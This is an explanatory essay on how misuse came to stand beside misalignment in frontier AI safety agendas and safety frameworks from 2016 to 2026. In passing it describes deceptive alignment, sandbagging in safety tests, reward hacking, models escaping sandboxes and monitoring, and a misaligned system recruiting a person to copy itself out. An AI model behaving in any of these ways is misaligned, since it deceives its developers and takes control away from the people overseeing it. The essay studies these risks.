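# How misuse came to stand beside misalignment in the safety agendas of frontier AI laboratories

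## From accidents only in 2016 to misuse as well

The best-known technical agenda for AI safety in 2016 dealt only with accidents, in which a badly designed system does harm that nobody intended. Between 2023 and 2025 the leading laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published agendas that also cover misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. These agendas treat misuse as a technical problem alongside misalignment, in which the system itself acts against its developer's intent.

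### The basic terms

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the word "accident" the technical meaning used here. An accident is unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of a machine learning system, a program that learns its behaviour from data. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which may knock over a vase in its way if its designers reward it only for cleaning quickly.

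Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A hacker who gets a company's model to help attack critical infrastructure is misusing that model.

Misalignment has several meanings in the literature. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses a fairly specific one, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In the paper's example, a system gives confident answers that human overseers cannot fault, although the system knows the answers are wrong. The paper defines "knowingly" very broadly, so even an instinct-like bias that the model learned in training counts.

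Shah and colleagues divide what Amodei and colleagues called accidents in 2016 into misalignment and mistakes. A mistake is harm that a system causes without knowing that its output would cause it, as when an AI agent burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Amodei and colleagues had used nearly the same case as an example of an accident, with an agent that overloads a power grid after misjudging how much power a region needs.

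Structural risk is harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that no single party could have prevented. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give an example from nuclear deterrence. If AI made it much easier to track missile submarines, a country that relies on its submarines to strike back might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive. In this example, nobody misuses AI and every AI system works as its designers intended.

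These terms overlap. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company, which would be both misuse and misalignment. One objection to "accident", raised in the discussion of the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, is that the word leaves no room for negligence, where a developer did not want a disaster but took the risk anyway. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, though he granted that in other settings the word does suggest that nobody is at fault.

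### What the 2016 paper left out

Amodei and his co-authors worked at Google Brain (then one of Google's AI research groups), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described five research problems: avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift. They grouped these problems by where in the design process something goes wrong.

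A designer may write down the wrong objective. This can cause side effects, such as the broken vase, or reward hacking, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. A designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, which is the problem of oversight. A robot cannot ask the staff about every object before throwing it away, for example. Or the objective may be fine but the learning may go badly, as when a robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet to see what happens, or carries habits from a factory floor into an office where they do damage. In all of these cases, the designer means well and does not expect the harm.

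The introduction to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* expressed strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, then turned to accidents as "another class of problem". Near the end, the paper listed related problems in a line each. Under "Abuse", it asked how to prevent people from using machine learning systems to attack or harm others, and cited only a 2015 open letter about autonomous weapons. It added that research on all the topics in the list had "both urgency and great promise".

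Amodei et al. (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave no separate reason for setting aside abuse. They chose accidents because they wanted problems that were ready for experiments on existing systems, and because they thought public debate about superintelligent machines had led to speculation without precision. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, made the same point to a wider audience when he announced the paper on Google's research blog. OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), equated preventing accidents with ensuring "that AI systems do what people actually want them to do," a standard that a system carrying out a criminal's wishes would also meet.

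A footnote in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests a further reason. It distinguishes security, where an adversary attacks somebody else's legitimate system, from abuse, where the adversary controls the system. Its example of a security problem is a criminal who fools a face recognition program, and its example of abuse is a criminal who "trains a 'smart hacker' system to break into a website". The second criminal builds his own tool, so there is no separate developer whose wishes he defies, no terms of use, and nobody who could refuse his request. The current definition of misuse, with its clause about the developer's intent, assumes a company that makes a powerful general model and lets strangers use it. Hardly any company did this in 2016, and it is hard to see what experiment on abuse the paper could have proposed to a machine learning laboratory.

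The narrow scope persisted in the literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited (2024)* still treated the five problems as a commonly cited taxonomy of AI safety and tested three of them against real deployments to find what the framework missed.

### Added, or restored?

An earlier and broader agenda raises the question of whether the laboratories later added misuse to AI safety or restored it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015. It drew on a conference held that year and accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Amodei and colleagues remarked that it covered several other topics and treated accidents only briefly.

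Security is one of four areas of technical research in that document, alongside verification, validity and control. The document defines it as "how to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", which means protecting AI systems from attackers. Under the 2016 footnote's distinction, this is security rather than abuse. Russell and colleagues also considered abuse. They thought it probable that people would use machine learning in cyberattacks, and wrote that in the long run such attacks "may be extremely effective". They also asked whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists, but put that question under law and ethics rather than computer science. Their technical proposals were defensive: software with fewer exploitable flaws, and machine learning that detects intrusions or analyses malware. They did not propose a programme for making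 a model refuse harmful requests or for finding the users who make them.

So "added" describes the later change better, though "restored" would be partly accurate, because the 2015 document covered malicious people and the 2016 paper narrowed the scope to accidents. But the 2015 document dealt with attacks on AI systems and the spread of weapons. The laboratories later took up a new task, keeping their own customers from getting dangerous help from their models.

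### Malicious use becomes a research subject

The change began with research on misuse. In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at a workshop in Oxford, which led to a report by 26 authors a year later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers people who use AI to harm others on purpose, and distinguishes this from the unintended harm that it describes as the subject of the AI safety literature. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the 2016 authors, also signed this report.

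The central argument of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is that AI could lower the cost of attacks that are now limited by the supply of human labour and skill. An attacker who writes fraudulent emails, for instance, has to choose between tailoring a few messages to their victims and sending many crude ones. If software can do the tailoring, the attacker no longer has to choose, and more people can carry out more attacks on more targets. Brundage and colleagues also expected new kinds of attack, such as impersonation by synthetic speech, and expected attacks in general to become better targeted and harder to trace. Their examples covered digital security, physical security (such as swarms of small drones) and political security (such as surveillance and automated propaganda). They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

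For AI researchers, the recommendations mattered more than the scenarios. Brundage and colleagues asked them to let the possibility of misuse influence "research priorities and norms", and to borrow methods from computer security. These methods included red teaming, in which people try to defeat a protection in order to test it; assessing the risks of research before publishing it; and "central access licensing", under which outsiders can use a system without holding a copy of it. Abuse, which in 2016 had received a single question with a single reference, now had a threat analysis and a list of measures to try.

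The report was a forecast, and its evidence for attacks with AI came largely from demonstrations and extrapolation. It covered people who deploy AI technology or who compromise an AI system, but did not yet look at misuse from the position of a company with customers. Most of its proposals for developers concerned what to publish and how openly, the question OpenAI faced a year later.

### GPT-2 and the decision to withhold a model

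On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model, the dataset or the training code, because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It named misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. Miles Brundage and Dario Amodei helped write the announcement.

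OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had long argued over whether to publish work that others could misuse. Critics thought the company had handled the release poorly. EFF, the American digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but wrote that the release strategy could have been much better and objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

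OpenAI then released larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months while it studied misuse. In *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, it reported Cornell research in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. People had picked the GPT-2 samples by hand, as a propagandist would. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's best detector of GPT-2 text was right about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. When OpenAI published the full model, however, it wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

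This record is weak evidence for or against the original fears. Nine months passed without strong evidence of misuse, but OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and the largest model was not public during that time. There is also no evidence in the record that withholding the model prevented any harm, and by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

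The episode had a clearer effect on how laboratories worked. For the first time, a developer had made a prominent decision about a general-purpose language model on grounds of misuse. To justify each further release, it needed machine learning researchers to measure how persuasive the text was, how easily others could adapt the model, and how well a detector worked. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written in 2016 with no comparable decision pending. The episode also showed that withholding a model only delays misuse until someone else builds an equivalent, and that once the developer releases the model, it can no longer control who uses it.

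### A third category

Three days before the GPT-2 announcement, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in their essay on the legal and security website *Lawfare* that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become "a prevailing approach in the field". People in policy circles, at least, were considering misuse alongside accidents well before the laboratories wrote it into their technical agendas.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this pair of categories too narrow because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. Their counterexample was an Uber self-driving car that struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the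 brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors and felt they had to impress a new chief executive, pressures that better vision software would not have removed.

Their reasoning ties each category to a remedy. Preventing misuse means trying to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while preventing accidents means trying to make the engineer more careful or more competent. Changing any one party's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk, so the remedy has to be a shared rule or institution. Researchers can use such a scheme to decide which risks a technical agenda should cover. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, later sorted risks by remedy in much the same way, and left structural risks out of their paper largely because a developer can do little about them alone. The threefold division has also survived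 in official use. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, lists the report's categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

### Models with users

Dealing with misuse became daily work for AI developers once they gave outsiders access to their models. In June 2020 OpenAI began to let outside developers and researchers use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API), which lets an outside program send text to a model that runs on the company's computers. This was roughly the kind of central access that Brundage and colleagues had proposed. It allowed OpenAI to review what customers planned to build, limit how much text they generated, watch for abuse and cut people off.

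Two years later OpenAI described the results in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with Brundage as first author. It had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3, many of them in ways it had not prepared for. OpenAI had worried most about influence operations (organised political disinformation) and had built its rules and monitoring around them, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people using the model to act out racist fantasies. Some early safeguards were ineffective. The company had capped the length of GPT-3's output because it thought propagandists needed long articles, but a pilot study showed that the cap made little difference to how often users broke the rules.

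This is a company's account of its own work, and it gives no breakdown of the hundreds of cases. Its examples are also very different from the attacks on infrastructure that later agendas discuss. But it does establish that a developer could now observe and measure misuse of a general-purpose model, and that forecasts alone were a poor guide to it. In response, OpenAI trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as hate speech or self-harm, and used them to detect forbidden content and to filter the training data for new models. Commercial growth also came to depend on this work. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API after it became more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

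In the same period, models became better at doing what users asked. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions, as a step towards long-term alignment, and found that developers overwhelmingly preferred them to plain GPT-3. OpenAI also noted that what is useful to a user can differ from what is good for society. The 2016 description of safety, building systems that do what people actually want, had worked while those people were well-meaning designers. Once anyone could sign up to use a model, its developer also had to decide which wants it should serve.

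Academic agendas widened too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the accidental problems described in the 2016 paper with a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The survey's list of unsolved problems includes "systemic safety", which covers issues such as cyber threats that AI makes worse.

### The commitments of 2023

Until 2023, laboratories could choose whether to work on misuse. That year governments began explicitly asking them to address it. In July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, which the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), listed as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the commitments, published by the White House as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team their models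 for misuse and national security concerns. They were to give significant attention to whether a model lowers the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons and whether it helps people find and exploit flaws in software. The same list mentions models that might copy themselves, a concern about control. The companies also promised research on interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, and on making systems more robust against misuse. The best-known safety agenda of 2016 had not covered robustness against misuse.

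Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. It also issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of nine practices, to help readers judge those policies. Six of the practices came from the July commitments. "Preventing and monitoring model misuse" was one of two that the government added because it thought the commitments insufficient. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all published their policies, according to the government press notice *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

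At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). One sentence of the declaration names both deliberate misuse of AI and "unintended issues of control" over systems that may not follow human intent as sources of serious risk. The signatories also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to prevent both.

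The summit's discussions help explain why misuse appealed to governments. The UK government's summaries of the roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), cover misuse first and loss of control third. Participants in the misuse session concluded that models of the GPT-4 class already made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and that the risk would grow. Those who discussed loss of control judged current systems relatively easy to control and were unsure whether anyone could ever build one that escapes human oversight, though they could not rule out an existential threat from future systems. Ministers could thus describe misuse as an existing problem, though a small one, in fields where they already had agencies and experts.

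None of these texts was legally binding, but a frontier developer that wanted to be in good standing with these governments now needed a public plan for people who would misuse its models as well as for models that might escape its control. The laboratories had begun working on misuse before these texts appeared. OpenAI had published its account of GPT-3 more than a year before the White House commitments.

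## Where the laboratories' documents place misuse

The laboratories set out their plans for addressing misuse in two kinds of document. A research agenda lists the problems a group will work on and why. A safety framework is a company policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to the protections a model must have before the company uses or releases it. Both cover misuse and misalignment, but the agendas devote more space to misalignment, while most of the frameworks focus on misuse.

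### Google DeepMind's four areas

The most detailed agenda is the April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. They plan for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They focus on severe harm, which they define as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and leave society to decide where that threshold lies. A disaster that permanently destroys humanity is clearly above it, while a fatal self-driving car crash is below it because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes.

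Shah and colleagues define four areas of risk:

| Area | Definition | Main driver | Treatment in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the AI system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Full chapter |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Full chapter |
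| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know it would have consequences the developer did not intend | The real world is complex | Out of scope |
| Structural risks | Harm from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, which changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented | Incentives, culture and similar forces | Out of scope |

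The table groups together risks that similar measures would reduce. Shah and colleagues therefore sort risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. They reason that measures against a hostile person differ greatly from measures against a hostile AI system.

A blackout, for example, could belong to any of the four areas. If a hacker told an AI system to attack the power grid, that would be misuse, and developers could address it by keeping such people from using the capability. If the system running the grid caused the blackout knowing that its developer would object, that would be misalignment, and developers would need to address it in how they train and supervise the system. If the system caused the blackout only because it lacked a maintenance record, that would be a mistake, which better information could prevent. If the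 blackout happened because competing power companies had each cut their safety margins in response to their rivals, the risk would be structural.

The paper's definition of misuse varies. The summary refers to a user who "instructs" the system, while the chapter on risks covers any intentional harmful use, including modifying or deploying the system. The wider definition includes people who steal a model's weights (its parameters). A thief can often remove the model's safeguards with some further training, and never has to get a request past the company.

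Whether harmful behaviour is misalignment or a mistake depends on what the system "knows", and Shah and colleagues give a more precise test. Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must be present in the system or its training. A system that tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system. A system that rejects loan applicants because some part of it responds to their membership of a minority group is misaligned, even if it could not put the reason into words.

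Misalignment in this sense is very broad. Shah and colleagues trace it to two sources, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. In specification gaming, the reward or the training data encourages something the designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. These resemble the wrong objectives and the failures in unfamiliar surroundings that Amodei and his co-authors described in 2016.

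### Why the paper sets two areas aside

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with them. They argue that testing and similar practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI. Any defences a developer already needs against attackers should also stop honest errors. Efforts to make AI systems more capable should reduce mistakes too, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.

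This argument depends on people taking the usual precautions, and the paper identifies two settings where severe harm from a mistake is most plausible. The first is original research, where an AI system might develop a destructive technology without realising the danger. The paper's example is "mirror life", which a system might have developed in this way if scientists had not already warned about it. The second is military use, where competition could push a country to deploy a system despite extreme stakes. The suggested measures include keeping AI out of such situations, checking each action before a system carries it out, and deploying systems in stages.

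Shah and colleagues also leave out structural risks, which a developer can do little about alone. Each tends to need its own remedy, and choosing one may require a wider political debate. Some of the technical work could still help. For instance, if developers learn to align models to any target they choose, governments will find it easier to regulate models with loosely worded standards. They concede that a purely technical paper is incomplete, and call governance "equally if not more important".

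The paper stresses that its four areas are not a strict categorisation. They can overlap, because they are meant to help a developer choose protections, who can apply those from two areas at once. When a misaligned system recruits a malicious person, for example, the paper proposes starting with the measures against both misuse and misalignment, and it leaves measures specific to the combination to future work. The areas also do not cover every harm. Harm the developer intends seems to fit none of the four definitions, since misuse and misalignment both require that the harm go against the developer's intent.

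### Splitting up loss of control

The hardest case for this scheme is loss of control, the fear that people will no longer be able to direct or stop AI systems. The first International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, treats loss of control as a separate risk and distinguishes three forms. In the intentional active form, somebody sets an AI system to undermine human control. In the unintentional active form, the system does this although nobody wanted it to. In the passive form, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they stop exercising real oversight.

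Shah and colleagues have no separate category for loss of control. They put the intentional form under misuse, the unintentional form under misalignment and the passive form under structural risk. The intentional form involves a person who wants to release an AI system that nobody controls. They expect protections against this person to look more like those against a terrorist who wants help with a weapon than those against a system that goes wrong by itself, since a developer would try to keep either person from getting the capability.

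This split works well for prevention but less well once the system is running, because the people trying to stop it would face much the same problem whether or not somebody had released it on purpose. The paper also covers loss of control only in part, because the split puts its passive form out of scope with the other structural risks. That form includes "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence over society step by step.

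### OpenAI's two lists and Anthropic's core views

Two years earlier, in February 2023, OpenAI had published a statement of its plans for AGI, which it expected to carry "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". It did not define the three terms. It planned to release more powerful systems gradually and learn from their use, develop new alignment techniques, and encourage a global conversation about governance. OpenAI said that "empowering malicious actors" might one day lead it to change how it released models, but it proposed no technical research on the problem. Near the end, it warned that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could do grievous harm to the world, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could too.

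The second list, in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, dates from March 2025, a month before the Google DeepMind paper. Its three categories are human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption, and this time OpenAI defines each one. "Misaligned AI" replaces "drastic accidents", a term that recalls the vocabulary of 2016. OpenAI defines it as behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent", and its examples include actions on a user's behalf that have unintended bad consequences. Shah and colleagues would count some of those as mistakes. Societal disruption covers rising inequality, social tension and shifts in values, as well as the risk that authoritarian countries pull ahead of democratic ones by making better use of AGI.

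OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define misuse differently. OpenAI defines it as people applying AI "in ways that violate laws and democratic values". Its examples include phishing, scams, censorship, surveillance and personalised propaganda. OpenAI says that each of its three kinds of failure can affect anything from one person to all of humanity. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind count harm as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent, and they focus on severe harm. A government's use of a model for mass censorship with the developer's approval would be misuse by OpenAI's definition but not by Google DeepMind's.

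*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post announcing Google DeepMind's paper, used a third wording. It described misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system "for harmful purposes", without mentioning the developer, and called the third area "accidents" instead of "mistakes". The paper's narrower definition of misuse is easier to turn into a test, because a company knows which uses it has forbidden. OpenAI's definition covers abuses that a developer might permit, but somebody then has to decide which uses violate democratic values.

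In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic presented safety mainly as a question of alignment. The document starts from the belief that AI could change the world about as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps beginning within a decade. The abstract describes the problem as a lack of understanding of how to make such systems "safe and aligned with human values", and Anthropic's research as an effort to understand, evaluate and align them. It does not list deliberate misuse separately. Shah and colleagues later wrote that their own discussion was most similar to Anthropic's, but with much more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. Monitoring and security also protect against hostile users.

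### How equal the two problems are in the agendas

In their abstract, Shah and colleagues give misuse and misalignment equal standing as the two problems they focus on, but the body of the paper devotes more pages to misalignment. The misalignment chapter takes up about 38 pages (70–108) and the misuse chapter about 14 (56–70). The earlier chapter describing the risks has about six pages on misalignment and three on misuse. Interpretability, one of the lines of research in the misalignment chapter, takes up about ten pages.

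Page counts are a crude measure of priority. Some of the material on misalignment, such as monitoring and access control, comes from computer security and also helps against misuse. Google DeepMind also puts its misuse strategy into practice through a separate document, its safety framework, so the paper did not have to include all the detail. Misalignment may also need more pages because less of it is settled. The paper calls it an open problem and says that nobody knows whether the proposed approach to oversight will work in practice.

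The paper is more direct about priorities in its section on misalignment, which describes deceptive alignment as "the risk we are most concerned about". A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not want, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. The paper describes the likelihood of this as very uncertain. It predicts that AI systems will become good enough at planning and describes flawed rewards as very common, but reports no observed case of a system generalising from such rewards to a harmful long-term goal. It rates that generalisation as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. The quoted remark may compare deceptive alignment only with other forms of misalignment, but the paper contains no comparable statement about any form of misuse.

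OpenAI's 2025 document has a similar balance. After its list of three failures, it sets out five principles: embracing uncertainty, defence in depth, methods that scale, human control and community effort. Much of the text on methods that scale and human control is about aligning and supervising models more intelligent than people. Misuse comes up under other headings, for example as something OpenAI expects to learn about by releasing models gradually. OpenAI now attributes its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 to its earlier view that AGI would arrive suddenly, which called for extreme caution with the systems of the day. It has since come to expect gradual progress, in which releasing a system helps the company learn how people misuse it.

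### What the safety frameworks track

The balance between misuse and misalignment is different in the safety frameworks. These rely on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give someone real help in causing severe harm. When a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company has to add protections.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed in December 2025. METR found that the threats they covered most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and that only some covered deceptive alignment, autonomous replication (models that copy themselves and keep running)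 and advanced persuasion.

METR's list of the threats in each policy shows that more policies cover misuse than misalignment. All twelve include some form of misuse. Eleven mention biological or chemical weapons, while the policy of Cohere, a developer of language models for businesses, lists malware and child sexual exploitation instead. Ten mention cyberattacks, and six include automated AI research. Only the policies of Google DeepMind, the South Korean company Naver and Elon Musk's xAI name misalignment or loss of control as a category, though those of Magic and Microsoft have closely related categories for self-replicating or highly autonomous models. The policies of Meta and the Emirati company G42 list only cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

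This count somewhat understates the attention to misalignment, because METR listed only the main threats in each policy. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had misalignment requirements that took effect when a model became dangerous in some other way. Automated AI research is also hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. A model that greatly speeds up AI development could bring on misuse, misalignment and structural risks sooner, even if the model is not misaligned and its user is not malicious.

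Three of the companies have revised their frameworks repeatedly. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Framework | Misuse | Misalignment | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | No tracked category, but safeguards required at a high level of cyber capability | Tracked |
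| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | A lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness | Two critical levels |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones | A threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | One threshold |

### OpenAI's revisions

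The critical blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI's first framework had a single sentence on alignment, and calls that sentence "extremely frustrating". The post describes the second version, of April 2025, as much better because it prominently addresses misalignment inside the company, but still calls that version's safeguards against misaligned models inadequate.

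In the second version, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, or that can automate serious cyberattacks. For a model that can automate such attacks, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI, because a model with strong hacking skills that could also carry out long plans without human direction might break out of the sandboxes and monitoring systems OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk. Cyberattack is the only tracked category with this additional requirement. A model that can do the work of a mid-career research engineer triggers only security controls, which protect it from theft.

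OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track help explain why frameworks concentrate on misuse. A capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological weapons meet these criteria fairly easily, since experts can write down what a novice would need to know and test whether a model supplies it.

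Several capabilities linked to misalignment did not meet OpenAI's criteria in 2025, so the company made them "research categories". They include long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. OpenAI says such capabilities either need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, or cause no direct harm themselves but could weaken existing safeguards. It also put nuclear and radiological weapons among the research categories, so this form of misuse did not meet the criteria either. The emphasis on misuse therefore probably reflects what companies know how to test as well as what they worry about most.

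In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework has four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI defines loss of control mainly by its outcome, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so this one category includes much of what Shah and colleagues divide between areas.

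OpenAI now lists loss of control under its own heading, beside the categories of misuse, and sets three tiers for it. At the lowest, a model deceives people only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. At the highest, monitoring cannot reliably detect whether the model is evading human control. Except for the risks of self-improvement, OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" and says they may change substantially. It is less sure how to measure loss of control than cyberattacks or biological weapons, whose tiers have no such warning. Its approach to harmful manipulation is also exploratory.

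### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind has changed where misalignment appears in its framework. The first version, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The second version, published in February 2025, added a section on deceptive alignment beside misuse, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Dragan and colleagues report that two outside safety groups, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, advised on this section. The section appeared two months before the paper with the four areas.

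In September 2025 the third version gave misalignment its own set of "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protections. The same version also added harmful manipulation to its list of misuse risks, meaning the misuse of a highly manipulative model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google DeepMind said it had developed new tests for this risk, including studies with human participants.

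In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind merged the sections on misalignment and machine learning research. The critical levels in the merged section concern only how far a model speeds up or automates AI research. Misalignment instead has a "tracked" level, a new and lower kind of threshold. A model reaches it when its understanding of its own situation and its ability to get around basic oversight are good enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The company then assesses the risk periodically and, if it judges the risk unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

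The change removed misalignment's separate critical levels, which can look like a demotion. It can also mean earlier action, because a tracked level applies before harm could reach a severe scale. Its effect will depend on how strictly the company applies the new level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judged the update an improvement overall but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

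The framework's misuse section and merged section describe similar procedures, in which Google DeepMind develops safeguards, tests them and reviews the remaining risk before release. Footnotes refer readers to the misuse and misalignment chapters of the 2025 paper for the methods. The main difference is that the misalignment review also covers high-risk uses inside the company, where a model could do damage without any outside user. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires a review only before it releases a model to outsiders, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with its own staff. The framework also recommends stronger protection against theft for models that automate AI research than for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks.

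### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months after its *Core Views*. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that version matched protections to levels of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time.

Anthropic later added misalignment to the policy through the threshold for automated AI research. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In a February 2026 note, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published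 a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy did not yet require one.

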